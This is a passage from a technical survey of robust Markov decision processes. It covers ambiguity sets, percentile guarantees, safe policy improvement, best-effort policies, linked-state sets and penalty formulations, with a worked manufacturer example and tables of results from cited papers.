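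Against this kind of adversary, the agent may also do better if its policy can depend on the time step. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, the agent starts in X or Y with equal probability, and γ is 1/2. Under one model, the first action in X earns 1 and Y is a dead end. Under the other, the second action in X earns 1 and Y leads to X. The wrong action in X earns nothing. Transitions are deterministic, so the adversary is unsure of the agent's position only at the first step. The best stationary policy takes the first action in X with probability 3/5 and guarantees 3/10. A policy that takes it with probability 5/8 at the first step and 1/2 afterwards guarantees 5/16.

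The next table shows whether v* is always the most an agent with memory can guarantee. The rows for rectangular sets follow Wang and colleagues' classification. "No" means the agent can sometimes guarantee more.

| Ambiguity set and agent | One fixed model | Model changes on a schedule | Model reacts to the past |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-action-rectangular | yes | yes | yes |
| State-rectangular and convex, agent may randomise | yes | yes | yes |
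| State-rectangular but not convex, agent may randomise | no | yes | yes |
| State-rectangular, agent may not randomise | no | no | yes |
| States linked, agent may randomise | no | no | yes, if the adversary sees the current state |

So the modeller doesn't have to settle the timing question for convex rectangular sets if the agent can randomise, but the question matters a great deal for linked sets. Wang and colleagues suggest using an adversary that reacts to the past when the agent cannot observe some of the real environment's variables, because the environment's transitions will then seem to depend on history.

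### Building a set from records

A modeller usually builds an ambiguity set from data by taking the observed frequencies as the nominal rows and putting a ball around each. For L1 balls, the bound by Weissman and colleagues gives a radius at which, with a chosen probability, every ball contains its true row.

When the sets contain the true transition model, the guarantee holds for every policy at once, so it still holds for the policy the agent picks as best. Behzadian, Russel and colleagues (2019), in *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs*, prove this for sets of any shape, including those that link the states. They argue that the decision maker wants the policy that maximises the return it achieves with a chosen probability, such as 95%. Optimising this "percentile criterion" is NP-hard, and the robust problem gives a lower bound on it.

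This lower bound can be very loose. The Weissman bound contains the term 2^S, so the number of observations needed per row grows roughly in proportion to the number of states. To keep the radius at 0.4 with five actions and 95% confidence, the agent needed about 270 observations per row with 20 states, and it would need about 1,860 with 200. The 2^S counts the subsets of next states, any of which may be less likely than its observed frequency. If the modeller knows how the next states rank by value, only S of these subsets matter: the best state, the best two and so on. *Beyond Confidence Regions* (Petrik and Russell, 2019) derives a smaller radius for that case, which needs only 190 observations per row with 200 states.

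Combining the rows adds caution. With 100 rows and 95% confidence overall, each row's ball must contain the true row with probability 99.95%. The adversary then places every row at the worst edge of its ball. Suppose a policy's return depends equally on 20 rows, each estimated from separate records. Random errors partly cancel, so the typical error in the return is about √20, or 4.5, times that from one row. The adversary makes every error lower the return, so the total is 20 times the error from one row, which is an implausible combination even though each row is plausible by itself.

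Petrik and Russell point out that a region containing the true model protects every policy and every value function, while the agent needs protection only for the policy it adopts. This weaker protection is enough in a Bayesian analysis, because once the data are given the policy is fixed and only the true model is still random. The guarantee then depends on the modeller's prior. The set need not contain the true row, as long as some row in it has an average value at least as low as the true row's.

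Their method, RSVF, builds sets on this principle. It solves the robust problem with small sets and checks whether they are safe for the resulting value function. If not, it adjusts them to be safe for that value function and all the earlier ones, then solves again. The method may never stop, in which case the agent can use ordinary regions for the rows that still fail the check.

In one experiment, the agent evaluated a single action with five possible next states, using 200 simulated data sets and a confidence level of 95%. An exact method should fail, meaning that its guarantee exceeds the true value, about 5% of the time. Ordinary regions, whether built from the Weissman bound or a Bayesian posterior, never failed, while RSVF failed about 5% of the time. On RiverSwim, a standard test problem with several states, every robust method, including RSVF, had a failure rate of zero over 100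 simulated data sets. A method with a true failure rate of 5% would get through 100 runs without a failure less than 1% of the time. Since RSVF failed at about the intended rate for one row, most of its excess caution on the full problem probably comes from the way it combines rows. Petrik and Russell expect that non-rectangular sets would help.

### Shape matters more than size

Two uncertainty sets with the same confidence level can guarantee very different returns. Behzadian and colleagues use an example with one uncertain row and three possible next states, with rewards of 0.25, 0.25 and −1. The posterior mean probabilities of these states are about 0.48, 0.48 and 0.04, as if they had been observed 10, 10 and 1 times. The goal is a return that the agent reaches with 80% probability.

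The split between the two good states is the most uncertain part, but it doesn't affect the return because both states give the same reward. The standard deviation is about 0.11 for each good state's probability and 0.045 for the bad state's. A ball that treats all three alike has to be wide enough to cover errors in the split, and the adversary can then use the whole radius to change the bad state's probability. Behzadian and colleagues instead make changes in the bad state's probability count four times as much toward the radius. The ball's volume stays about the same, but the range of average returns inside it halves.

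*Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Lobo, Zick and colleagues, 2024) returns to the same example and compares an equal-weight ball with the percentile itself.

| How the guarantee is computed | Guaranteed return |
|---|---|
| Equal weights, Behzadian and colleagues | −0.06 |
| Equal weights, L1 radius 0.277, Lobo and colleagues | 0.025 |
| Optimised weights, Behzadian and colleagues | 0.16 |
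| Percentile itself, Lobo and colleagues | 0.17 |

The exact percentile is 0.153, so the last two figures, which come from random samples, are slightly high. Optimised weights thus recover nearly all of what was lost by using the standard ball.

The general bound in Behzadian and colleagues' paper explains why. The span of a row's set is the largest difference between the average totals of any two rows in it, where a total is a reward plus the discounted value of the next state. The guaranteed return falls short of the best percentile return by at most the largest span divided by 1 − γ. This bound doesn't depend on the set's volume. Choosing weights that give a small span requires the values of the next states, which depend on the solution, so the algorithm uses values from the nominal model as a first guess. The guarantee holds even if the guess is poor, because the algorithm resets the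 radius after choosing the weights.

Lobo and colleagues score each action without building a set. They draw rows from the posterior, compute the average total for each sampled row, and take a low percentile of the results as the action's score. This operator is a contraction, so value iteration works as usual, and its fixed point is a lower bound on the percentile criterion. As data accumulate, the radius of the sets this method implies doesn't depend on the number of states, whereas the radius of Bayesian regions grows with it. But the method still takes a separate percentile for each state-action pair, so its pessimism still accumulates across rows.

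### Improving on the policy already in use

A company usually has a policy in place and wants to know whether a new one is better. A common safety test accepts the new policy only if its worst-case return exceeds the current policy's best-case return. This test assumes that the unknown transition model can be bad for the new policy and good for the current one.

Suppose the manufacturer currently spends nothing, and general demand can shift all four of the manufacturer's chances of reaching state 1 by the same amount, up to 0.1 either way. Starting from state 1, the manufacturer's return is between 6.59 and 24.40 if it spends nothing, and between 13.30 and 31.10 if it advertises and does research. The test compares the new policy's lowest return, 13.30, with the current policy's highest, 24.40, and rejects the change. But at any given level of demand, the new policy earns 6.70 more.

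Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, propose to maximise the worst-case gain over the current policy π₀ instead:

max over π of min over P in 𝒫 of [ R(π,P) − R(π₀,P) ].

The returns of the new policy and the current policy, π₀, are compared under the same model. The best worst-case gain over π₀ is never negative, because the agent can always keep π₀. In the paper's example, the current policy earns nothing in a well-understood state and then enters an uncertain one worth +10 or −10. The best policy earns a sure 1 before entering the same uncertain state, so it gains 1 under every model. The usual test still rejects it, because it compares the new policy's worst case, −9, with the current policy's best case, +10.

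Maximising the gain can lead to a different policy from maximising the worst-case return. Here are the returns of three policies under two models, adapted from another of their examples:

| Policy | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Current policy | 2 | 1 |
| New policy C | 3 | 1 |
| New policy D | 2 | 2 |

D has the highest worst-case return, 2, but it gains nothing if model 1 is true, and C gains nothing if model 2 is true. An even mix of C and D gains 1/2 under both models, although its worst-case return is only 1.5.

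The worst-case gain is much harder to compute than the worst-case return. It is NP-hard even when every state-action pair has its own ambiguity set and the new policy is fixed. The two policies share a transition row wherever they take the same action. A bad row lowers both returns, so whether it lowers the gain depends on how often each policy reaches that state, which depends on the rows elsewhere. Because the objective links the states in this way, the worst case can no longer be computed state by state.

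The problem is easy when the transitions under the current policy are known exactly. That policy's return is then a constant, so maximising the gain is an ordinary robust problem. Petrik and colleagues use this as a shortcut, treating the current policy's transition rows as exact and keeping the ambiguity for all other actions. Records usually come from running the current policy, so those rows tend to be the best known. If they are wrong, the smaller ambiguity set may not contain the true model, and the formal guarantee no longer holds.

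They tested the shortcut on a simulated website, averaging results over 40 runs, and on buying and selling energy with a battery, averaging over five runs. With few records, it improved on the current policy much more than the usual test did, because it changed the policy only in states where the model was reliable. Optimising for the nominal model could produce a policy much worse than the current one. In the battery problem, the physics of charging was known, so only the movements between ten price levels were uncertain, not all 1,000 state-action pairs.

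This remedy can also fail under independence. If the manufacturer's four rows vary separately, the policy of advertising and doing research shares no row with the policy of spending nothing. The adversary can then choose unfavorable rows for one policy and favorable rows for the other, so the worst-case gain is 13.30 − 24.40 = −11.10, and the comparison is the same as in the usual test.

### Choosing among equally robust policies

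A modeller can sometimes make a robust policy less conservative without changing the uncertainty set. If several policies share the highest worst-case return, the agent can choose one that does better under the other models. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* formalizes this for stationary policies. One policy strictly dominates another if its return is at least as high under every model in the set and higher under at least one. A policy is best-effort if no other policy strictly dominates it.

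In the paper's example, an agent starts in a state with no reward and tries to reach one that gives a reward of 1 per visit. One action gets it there with probability ξ and the other with probability 2ξ, where ξ can be anything from 0 to 1/2. The worst case is ξ = 0, where every policy returns 0, so every policy is optimal for the worst case. But the second action is better for every other ξ. At ξ = 1/2 and γ = 0.9, always taking the second action returns 6.21, and always taking the first returns 4.50.

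For state-rectangular sets, some policy is always both best-effort and optimal for the worst case. To find one, the agent first solves the robust problem. If several policies tie, it chooses among them by maximising the return under the best plausible model. If some still tie, it compares how fast their returns rise as the model moves away from the worst case.

Existing software doesn't do this. The experiments used PRISM, a widely used tool for analysing Markov decision processes, on grids where an agent may slip and stay put. In every cell, each move came in two versions with the same worst case, one of which might slip less often. PRISM chose the better version in 21% to 90% of the cells, depending mostly on which version the input file listed first. A second run that optimised for the best case raised the share to 100%. On the largest grids, with 10,000 states, the second run added about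 11% to the running time.

Choosing a best-effort policy helps only when several policies tie for the best worst-case result. When only advertising was in doubt, the manufacturer's best robust policy gave up 4.15 if the estimate of 0.8 was right, and no equally robust policy does better. The paper leaves to future work the idea of searching among policies that are nearly optimal in the worst case. Its definition of best-effort also compares only stationary policies. In the two-action example where p can be anything from 0 to 1, the coin-tossing policy counts as best-effort, although an agent that learns from its first trip does at least as well under every p.

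Breaking ties also cannot fix a set that is too large. In the example with γ = 1/2, giving each action its own unknown makes every policy's worst-case value 0. Leaving is worth 2 after the second action and 1 after the first, so breaking the tie by best-case value picks the policy that always takes the second action. Under the shared p, that policy guarantees 0, while the best mix guarantees 0.85.

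## Ambiguity sets that link states

A modeller who knows that errors in different states are linked can use that knowledge instead of replacing the ambiguity set with its rectangular hull. Whether the agent can still find a good policy depends on the kind of link. Some links leave the problem about as easy as a rectangular one, in one important instance because they don't change the worst case. Others require a larger state space. For general sets, the available algorithms are either very slow or approximate.

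### Rows mixed from a few shared distributions

In a medical model, a patient's chances of getting worse may depend on the same genetics and physiology in every state of health. Goyal and Grand-Clement represent such common causes by a small number r of factors. Each factor w_i is an unknown distribution over next states, and every row of the transition table is a known mixture of the factors:

P(s,a,s') = Σ u_i(s,a) w_i(s').

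The weights u_i(s,a) are non-negative and add up to 1 for each state-action pair. Any ambiguity set can take this form with one factor for each row, so the model is useful only if it restricts the factors. Goyal and Grand-Clement require each factor to vary independently within its own set, and call such ambiguity sets r-rectangular.

Suppose the manufacturer's market is either busy or quiet at each step. A busy market leads to state 1 with probability 0.9, and a quiet one with probability 0.4. The market is busy with probability 0.8 after advertising, 0.2 after not advertising, 0.6 after research and 0 after no research. These numbers reproduce the original table. For advertising, 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.8. If the manufacturer trusts the probabilities of a busy market but allows an error of up to 0.1 in each market's probability of leading to state 1, two unknown numbers determine all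 four rows.

Each round of Goyal and Grand-Clement's value iteration has two steps:

1. For each factor, find the distribution in its set with the lowest average value, β_i = min Σ w_i(s') v(s').
2. In each state, choose the action with the highest score r(s,a) + γ Σ u_i(s,a) β_i.

The manufacturer's values converge to 13.30 and 3.41. In the worst case, the busy market is then worth 0.8 × 13.30 + 0.2 × 3.41 = 11.32, and the quiet market is worth 6.38. Advertising is worth 4 + 0.9 × (0.8 × 11.32 + 0.2 × 6.38) = 13.30, compared with 12.63 for not advertising. Each round requires one minimisation per factor instead of one per state-action pair. Goyal and Grand-Clement prove that some deterministic policy is optimal from every starting state, that it doesn't matter whether the agent or the adversary chooses first, and that one policy stays optimal for all discount factors close enough to 1.

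The guarantee of 13.30 is the same as when all four rows could vary independently by 0.1. Because the weights are never negative, the worst distribution for a factor is the same for every row that uses it, so one model minimises every row at once. The factor model saves computation, but its links never improve the guarantee.

Goyal and Grand-Clement nevertheless found their sets less conservative than state-rectangular ones in two tests, one on when to repair a machine and the other on which of three drug doses to give a patient. The table shows the results when each probability could be off by up to 0.09. Returns are scaled so that the ordinary optimal policy has a return of 100 under the nominal model.

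| | Machine, factor set | Machine, state-rectangular set | Drug, factor set | Drug, state-rectangular set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy, worst case | 90.04 | 85.46 | 35.63 | 31.51 |
| Robust policy, worst case | 90.04 | 86.62 | 36.56 | 38.69 |
| Robust policy, nominal model | 100.00 | 97.81 | 92.92 | 89.56 |
| Robust policy, average over 10,000 random models | 97.55 | 95.79 | 73.77 | 64.94 |

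The links between states cannot explain these differences, because the rewards in both tests ignore the next state. The sets also differ in size. In the machine problem, the factor set lets each row change by at most 3.16 times the margin in L1 distance. The state-rectangular set allows 4.47 times the margin for the two actions of a state together, and against a deterministic policy the adversary can put all of that on one row. The robust policy for the factor set was the ordinary policy in this problem, so optimising for robustness gained nothing. In the drug problem, the state-rectangular set has the higher robust guarantee, 38.69, although it is harsher on the ordinary policy. Its robust policy can randomise to dilute the adversary's shared budget.

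### When rewards depend on the next state

Goyal and Grand-Clement's results need their assumption that the reward for an action doesn't depend on the next state. To see why, we can add one state for each factor. Taking action a in state s moves the agent to factor state i with known probability u_i(s,a), and the unknown distribution w_i then determines the next ordinary state. As in the translation to turn-based games, each original step becomes two moves, with a discount factor of √γ per move. Every unknown distribution now belongs to a single state, so the enlarged problem is state-action-rectangular.

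If the reward depends on the next state, the reward for the second move must also depend on s and a. Each factor state must then include s and a, which requires a separate copy for each state-action pair. The same unknown w_i governs all the copies, so the states are linked again.

With such rewards, evaluating a policy is NP-hard even with one factor and one action. The proof uses the clique problem, which is to find the largest set of vertices in a graph with an edge between every two of them. Each vertex is a state, and the next state comes from the same unknown distribution p over the vertices, whatever the current state. The reward is 0 if an edge joins the current vertex to the next one, and 1 otherwise, including when the vertex repeats.

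The adversary lowers the expected reward by making consecutive vertices neighbours. Suppose that p gives positive probability to two vertices that no edge joins. The expected reward is linear in the probability shifted from one to the other, so the adversary can move their combined probability to one of them without raising the reward. Repeating this leaves p positive only on a clique. Rewards then come only from repeated vertices, and on a clique of k vertices the chance of a repeat is lowest, at 1/k, when p is uniform. The lowest expected reward per step is therefore 1 divided by the size of the largest clique.

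For a triangle with a fourth vertex attached to one corner, the answer is 1/3 per step. The state-by-state calculation gives 0 for this graph and for any other graph in which every vertex has a neighbour, because it sends the agent from each vertex straight to a neighbour.

Memory can help here too, even when the set is convex. Suppose there are two states and the next state is always state 1 with the same unknown probability p, anywhere from 0 to 1. The first action gives a reward of 0 if the state stays the same and −1 if it changes. The second gives 1 if the state changes and −1 if it stays the same. The best stationary policy takes the first action with probability 2/3, and its expected reward is −1/3 per step for every p. An agent can instead follow this policy for two steps, record the state it reached after the first, and from then on take the first action in that state and the second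 action in the other. Its expected reward is then −p(1 − p) per step, which is at least −1/4. At γ = 0.9 this raises the guaranteed discounted return from −3.33 to −2.66.

Rewards that depend on the next state cause no difficulty in convex state-rectangular sets. Adding one state for each possible transition makes the reward depend only on the current state, and the enlarged set remains state-rectangular.

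### A limit on the number of deviations

Mannor, Mebel and Xu proposed a different kind of link in 2012, under the title "Lightning does not strike twice". The nominal model P̂ holds at most steps, but the adversary may replace the current row with another plausible row up to K times along any path. The agent sees how many deviations the adversary has left. If v(s,j) is the value of state s with j deviations left, then

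v(s,j) = max over a of min { N(s,a,j), D(s,a,j−1) }.

N is the action's score under the nominal row, where each next state s' is worth v(s', j). D is its lowest score over the plausible rows, where s' is worth v(s', j − 1) because the adversary has used one of its j remaining deviations. When j is 0, only N remains. The problem is state-action-rectangular on K + 1 copies of the state space, one for each value of j, so a deterministic policy is enough, but its action can depend on j.

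Suppose that only advertising is in doubt. It normally leads to state 1 with probability 0.8, and a deviation lowers this to 0.7.

| Deviations left | Guaranteed return from state 1 | Advertise in state 1? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.20 | yes |
| 1 | 21.31 | yes |
| 3 | 19.88 | yes |
| 6 | 18.38 | yes |
| 7 or more | 18.05 | no |

The manufacturer pays for research in state 2 in every case. With up to six deviations left, it also advertises and accepts the risk. With seven or more, it does only research, as it would against an adversary with no limit on deviations.

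The count is the weak point of the model because the manufacturer would have to know whether advertising worked with probability 0.7 or 0.8 in a given period, and it can't tell this from the next state. The assumption makes more sense when deviations are visible events, such as a strike or a closed port.

In 2016, the same three authors generalised the idea to k-rectangular sets, for problems with a fixed number of steps in which the agent never visits a state twice. After each step the agent sees the table that the adversary used, and that table can limit which tables the adversary can use in other states. A set is k-rectangular if, for any group of unvisited states, the tables seen so far can leave at most k different sets of possible tables. In a state-rectangular set, the tables used in some states don't restrict those in others, so k is 1. With a budget of K deviations, only the number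 already used matters, so k is K + 1. The agent adds a label for the remaining possibilities to its state, which multiplies the number of states by at most k, and then works backwards from the last step.

Many natural sets need too many labels. If the same p between 0 and 1 governs several states, seeing p at one state leaves a single possibility for the others. That possibility is different for every p, so no finite k is enough. If the set is a union of l rectangular sets, the agent has to track which of them still fit the tables it has seen, and there can be up to 2^l − 1 combinations.

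### A short list of models

Sometimes the plausible models form a short list, such as one from each of several experts. Evaluating a policy is then easy, but finding the best policy is still hard if the list can grow with the size of the problem.

A reduction from 3-SAT again proves that the problem is hard for stationary policies. Each variable is a state where the agent answers "true" or "false", and each clause has its own transition model. Under a clause's model, the agent visits the variables in that clause one after another. It leaves with a reward of 0 as soon as one of its answers satisfies the clause, and receives −1 if none does. Some stationary policy has a worst-case return of 0 exactly when the formula has a solution. The proof doesn't cover agents with memory, because they could answer differently for different clauses.

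Branch-and-bound finds the best deterministic stationary policy without necessarily checking all of them. It fixes the actions in a few states and computes an upper bound on the return that any policy with those actions can guarantee. To compute the bound, it solves the ordinary decision problem under each model with those actions fixed, and takes the lowest of the optimal returns. If the bound doesn't exceed the guarantee of a policy already found, the search can drop the whole group.

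Suppose one expert says that advertising works as in the original table but research has no effect, and another says that research works as in the table but advertising has no effect. Spending nothing returns 15.49 from state 1 under both models. If the manufacturer fixes "advertise" in state 1, the most it can earn under the second expert's model is 5.68, which eliminates both policies that advertise. If it fixes "don't advertise", the most it can earn under the first expert's model is 15.49. Spending nothing is therefore the best deterministic policy. In bad cases the bounds eliminate few policies, and the search must check a large share of them, whose number grows exponentially with the number of states.

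### Adding the worst models one at a time

An agent can also use a short list of models when the ambiguity set is infinite. It starts with one or two models and finds the policy with the best worst-case return over the list. It then searches the full set for the worst model for that policy and adds it to the list. The agent repeats both steps with the longer list.

The search takes only two rounds on the example with states A and B, where the agent starts in either with equal chance and one unknown p affects both. The list starts with only the model p = 0. The best policy for that model takes the first action in both states and earns 1/2. Its worst model in the full set is p = 1, where it earns 0, so p = 1 is added to the list. The best policy for the two models mixes evenly in B and earns 1/4 under each. It also earns 1/4 under every other p, so the search ends with the optimal stationary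 policy.

Each round gives two bounds on the best guarantee. The best value over the list is an upper bound because the list leaves out some models, and the worst-case return of the current policy is a lower bound. Among stationary policies, the gap between the bounds shrinks to zero, but each round requires solving the problem for the listed models and then finding a worst model in the full set, and both tasks are NP-hard in general. If the search for the worst model stops too early, the lower bound may be too high, but the upper bound is valid whichever models are on the list.

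### Following the gradient

Li and colleagues study convex sets with any kind of link between states, described by q unknown numbers. One reason to use such sets is that, with many observations, the smallest confidence regions for a transition model are ellipsoids around the best estimate, which are generally not rectangular.

Their methods use the gradient of the return to search for the worst model. A small increase in P(s,a,s') changes the return in proportion to d(s,a) (r(s,a) + γ v(s')), where d(s,a) is the discounted number of times the agent takes action a in state s. Each row must still add up to 1, so raising some probabilities requires lowering others. A set that links states also limits which changes can happen together.

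Searching for the worst model by local descent can end at a model that is not the worst. For example, the agent passes a pair of gates in the 3-SAT proof with probabilities x and 1 − x, so with a single pair and no discounting, the return is x(1 − x). If x must lie between 0.1 and 1, descent from x = 0.4 ends at x = 0.1, where the return is 0.09 and no small allowed change lowers it. The worst case is x = 1, where the return is 0.

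Li and colleagues' exact method, projected Langevin dynamics, adds random noise to every downhill step and moves the result back into the set whenever it falls outside. In the example, the noise will eventually push x above 1/2, where the slope leads down to 1. With little noise and enough steps, the method ends at a model whose expected return is within any chosen ε of the worst case. But the proven bound on the number of steps grows exponentially with a power of q, and also like 1/ε raised to a power above 4, so the guarantee is useful only when there are few unknowns. On rectangular sets, Li and colleagues found the method about as fast as leading deterministic gradient methods.

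The faster method is a version of the Frank-Wolfe algorithm. Each step replaces the return with a linear approximation at the current model, finds the model in the set that minimises this approximation, and moves part of the way towards it. If the set is a polytope, each step requires solving one linear program. The method stops when the approximation predicts a further decrease in the return of no more than ε. With rewards between 0 and 1, this takes at most 8γ²/(ε²(1 − γ)⁵) steps. At γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, this worst-case bound is about 65 million, although typical problems usually need far fewer steps.

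The result can be a false minimum, and Li and colleagues bound the possible error by a measure of how far the set is from rectangular. The measure compares the linear approximation's minimum over the set with its minimum over the state-rectangular hull. In the gate example at x = 0.1, the approximation is 0.9 times the chance of passing the first gate plus 0.1 times the chance of passing the second. Its minimum is 0.18 over the set and 0.09 over the hull, where the gates vary separately. The difference, 0.09, is also the actual error.

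In general, the error is at most δ × (2ε + m), where m is the largest value of this measure over the set and δ is the largest ratio between the discounted visits to any state under two models in the hull. For a rectangular set, m is 0 and the method can come as close to the worst case as desired. The theorem requires that the agent can reach every state from every other state under every model in the hull. The gate example fails this condition, and in large problems δ can be very large even when the condition holds.

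Li and colleagues alternate between a "critic", which finds a nearly worst model for the current policy, and an "actor", which moves the policy a small step along the gradient under that model. The steps are small because the worst model can change with the policy, as it did in the example with the fork. The method reaches a stationary policy within ε of the best in a number of steps proportional to 1/ε⁴, so halving the error takes 16 times as many steps. They describe it as the first complete method with a guarantee of global optimality for non-rectangular sets.

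This count doesn't include the critic's work. Every step requires a nearly exact worst model, and for general sets the only one of Li and colleagues' methods that guarantees this is the Langevin method, whose running time is exponential in q. The Frank-Wolfe method could be used as the critic instead, but its error would remain in the result. Li and colleagues also mention an older approximation by Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem, which is efficient but accurate only for small ambiguity sets.

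### One ball around the whole table

Kumar and colleagues restrict their study to one simple kind of set, which contains every table within a total distance β of the nominal one. For the L2 distance, this means the squared changes over all rows sum to at most β².

Such a ball is less cautious than its hull because the adversary has to divide one budget among the rows. In the earlier example, where the return depends equally on 20 rows, the adversary does the most damage by spreading an L2 budget evenly. The total damage is then √20 times what the full budget would do to one row, compared with 20 times under the hull. The √20 factor matches how independent random errors typically add up.

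When β is 0.2 and the manufacturer's policy is to advertise and do research, the adversary lowers the chance of reaching state 1 by about 0.13 from state 1 and 0.056 from state 2. The drop is larger from state 1 because the manufacturer starts and spends more time there. The guaranteed return is 12.64, compared with 9.61 for the rectangular hull, which allows a drop of 0.14 in both states at once.

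To find the worst model in a ball, Kumar and colleagues split the adversary's choice into two parts. It first divides the budget by giving each state-action pair a radius b(s,a), and then solves an ordinary state-action-rectangular problem with those radii. In that problem, the worst model shifts every row in the same direction k, by an amount proportional to the row's radius:

P(s,a,s') = P̂(s,a,s') − b(s,a) k(s').

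The adversary therefore needs to choose only the radii and one direction, instead of a whole table. A good direction takes probability from states with high values under the nominal model, and a good division of the budget gives more to rows that the agent uses often. The two choices interact, because a shift can also send the agent to rows where the adversary has more budget.

The formula assumes β is small enough that no table in the ball has a negative entry. If any nominal probability is zero, no positive β works, so the formula does not apply to the many problems in which each action can lead to only a few states.

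Kumar and colleagues use bisection to find the penalty, the amount by which the worst-case return falls below the nominal one. Each guess halves the remaining range, but requires a maximisation to decide whether the true penalty is higher or lower. For L2 balls, this means choosing a vector x of non-negative radii, with fixed length, to make Ax as long as possible, where the matrix A depends on the policy and the guess. This problem is NP-hard for arbitrary matrices, but the matrices here have a special form, so this doesn't prove that evaluation over a ball is hard. They solve it approximately by computing the eigenvectors of AᵀA, setting negative entries to zero and keeping the best result. This takes time cubic in the number of state-action pairs.

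In tests with eight actions and various numbers of states, every method got the same amount of time. Bisection found much larger penalties than sampling random models from the ball or sampling random radii and directions. A general-purpose local optimiser over the radii and the direction found slightly larger penalties than bisection on average, but sometimes got stuck at a poor answer. Its small advantage suggests that the eigenvector step does not always find the worst model, in which case the computed guarantee is too high.

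Kumar and colleagues also use bisection to find the worst models for a policy-gradient method. They estimate that coming within ε of the best policy takes a total of about 1/ε⁸ iterations, assuming each bisection is exact. They suggest covering other ambiguity sets with a finite number of balls, but add that an accurate cover may need prohibitively many.

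## Penalties, gradients and learned models

Robust value iteration and policy iteration store a number for every state. That works for a stock-keeping problem with 200 states, but a walking robot's state is a list of joint angles and speeds, which has too many combinations to list. Programs for such problems store values and policies in neural networks and learn from sampled transitions. Solving a minimisation problem at every sample would make them much slower, so researchers have looked for substitutes that need less computation.

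### The minimum as a penalty

For a ball around a nominal row, the substitute is a penalty, and it is exact while the ball is small. Suppose the adversary adds a change u to the row. The entries of u sum to zero, because the new row must still add up to 1, and in an L1 ball their absolute values sum to at most the radius β. The score changes by Σ u(s') z(s'), where z(s') is again the total for next state s'. Since u sums to zero, subtracting the same number w from every total leaves this sum unchanged, so the loss is at most β times the largest |z(s') − w|. The best w lies halfway between the highest and the lowest total, which gives

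worst-case score = nominal score − β × (highest total − lowest total)/2.

The adversary attains this by moving probability β/2 from the best state to the worst. With totals of 10, 5 and 0, a nominal score of 6.5 and a radius of β = 0.4, the result is 6.5 − 0.2 × 10 = 4.5, as before.

Kumar, Levy and colleagues (2023), in *An Efficient Solution to s-Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes*, derive the same rule for every L_p ball. Only the measure of spread changes:

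| Ball | What the radius limits | Spread of the totals | Spread of 10, 5, 0 | Radius | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | sum of absolute changes | half the range | 5 | 0.4 | 4.5 |
| L2 | root of the sum of squared changes | root of the summed squared distances from the mean | 7.07 | 0.283 | 4.5 |
| L∞ | largest single change | sum of the upper half minus sum of the lower half | 10 | 0.2 | 4.5 |

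If rewards do not depend on the next state, the agent computes the spread of its value function once per round, subtracts γ × radius × spread from each reward, and then takes an ordinary greedy step.

For the manufacturer, a margin of 0.1 on every row is an L1 radius of 0.2. The policy of advertising and doing research guarantees returns of 13.30 and 3.41, a difference of 9.89, so the penalty is 0.9 × 0.1 × 9.89 = 0.89 per step. The discounted sum of these penalties is 8.90, which equals the gap between the nominal return of 22.20 and the guaranteed 13.30.

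The manufacturer incurs this penalty whatever it does, so equal doubt about all four rows left its decision unchanged. The same holds for any problem in which every row has the same radius, rewards ignore the next state and the formula is exact. Every robust value is then lower than the nominal one by the same constant, so the spread is unchanged and the best nominal policy is also the best robust policy. For robustness to change behaviour, the modeller has to give poorly known rows a larger radius or let the actions of a state share a budget.

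Something similar happens with "contamination" sets, in which the adversary may, with probability R, replace any row with one of its choice. It always picks a row that leads to the lowest-value state, which adds the same amount to every score. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Policy Gradient for Robust Markov Decision Processes* that this is an ordinary problem with a smaller discount factor, γ(1 − R).

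### Negative probabilities

The formula allows negative probabilities. In the example, the best state has a probability of 0.5, so the formula is exact up to a radius of 1.0. At a radius of 1.6 it gives 6.5 − 8 = −1.5, although no outcome is worth less than 0 and the true worst case is 0. This is still a valid lower bound for the row, because the formula minimises over all the genuine rows plus some with negative probabilities.

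The formula also fails at small radii wherever a nominal probability is zero. For example, with a radius of 0.4, the action that leads with certainty to the outcome worth 5 has a worst-case score of 4. The formula gives 5 − 2 = 3 because it takes 0.2 of the probability from the best state, which this action never reaches. In problems where each action leads to only a few states, nearly every row has zeros like this.

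Kumar, Derman and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes*, accept the extra caution and concede that their sets may include "absurd models". Kumar, Levy and colleagues partly remedy this by forbidding any transition with a nominal probability of zero and measuring the spread of values only over the states that an action can reach. Like a Kullback-Leibler ball, the set then leaves out every disaster missing from the records, and an action whose nominal outcome is certain carries no penalty.

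Replacing the minimum with a penalty in this way goes back to *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* (Derman, Geist and Mannor, 2021). That paper does not require the changes within a row of the transition matrix to sum to zero, so its penalty grows with the size of the values instead of their spread. Adding 100 to all three totals in the example leaves every comparison between outcomes unchanged, but it raises the paper's L2 penalty from about 3 to more than 50. The paper's convergence guarantee for value iteration also requires a very small radius, below about 0.025 with 20 states and γ = 0.9.

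### A charge for relying on one action

When the actions of a state share a budget, the penalty also depends on the policy. If the agent takes an action with probability π(a), each unit of budget the adversary uses on that action's row adds π(a) times the spread to the penalty. With an L1 budget, the adversary uses the whole budget on the most likely action, so the penalty is radius × spread × the largest π(a). With an L2 budget, the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities replaces the largest π(a). In both cases, the penalty is smaller when the agent mixes its actions.

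To see how much less, keep the first action, with its score of 6.5, and let the second have probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 of the same totals, for a score of 5. Radius times spread is 2 in each case:

| Shared budget | Penalty | Best mix of the two actions | Guaranteed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 2 × largest probability | 0.50 and 0.50 | 4.75 |
| L2 | 2 × root of the summed squares | 0.81 and 0.19 | 4.55 |
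| L∞ | 2 | 1 and 0 | 4.50 |

As before, the adversary can move first, and it cuts the highest scores to the lowest common level θ that its budget allows. In the L1 case the two cuts, 6.5 − θ and 5 − θ, must sum to 2, so θ is 4.75. In the L2 case the squares of the cuts must sum to 4. Kumar, Levy and colleagues prove that the best policy uses only the actions that score above θ. For L1 it gives these actions equal probabilities, and for L2 it gives them probabilities proportional to their cuts.

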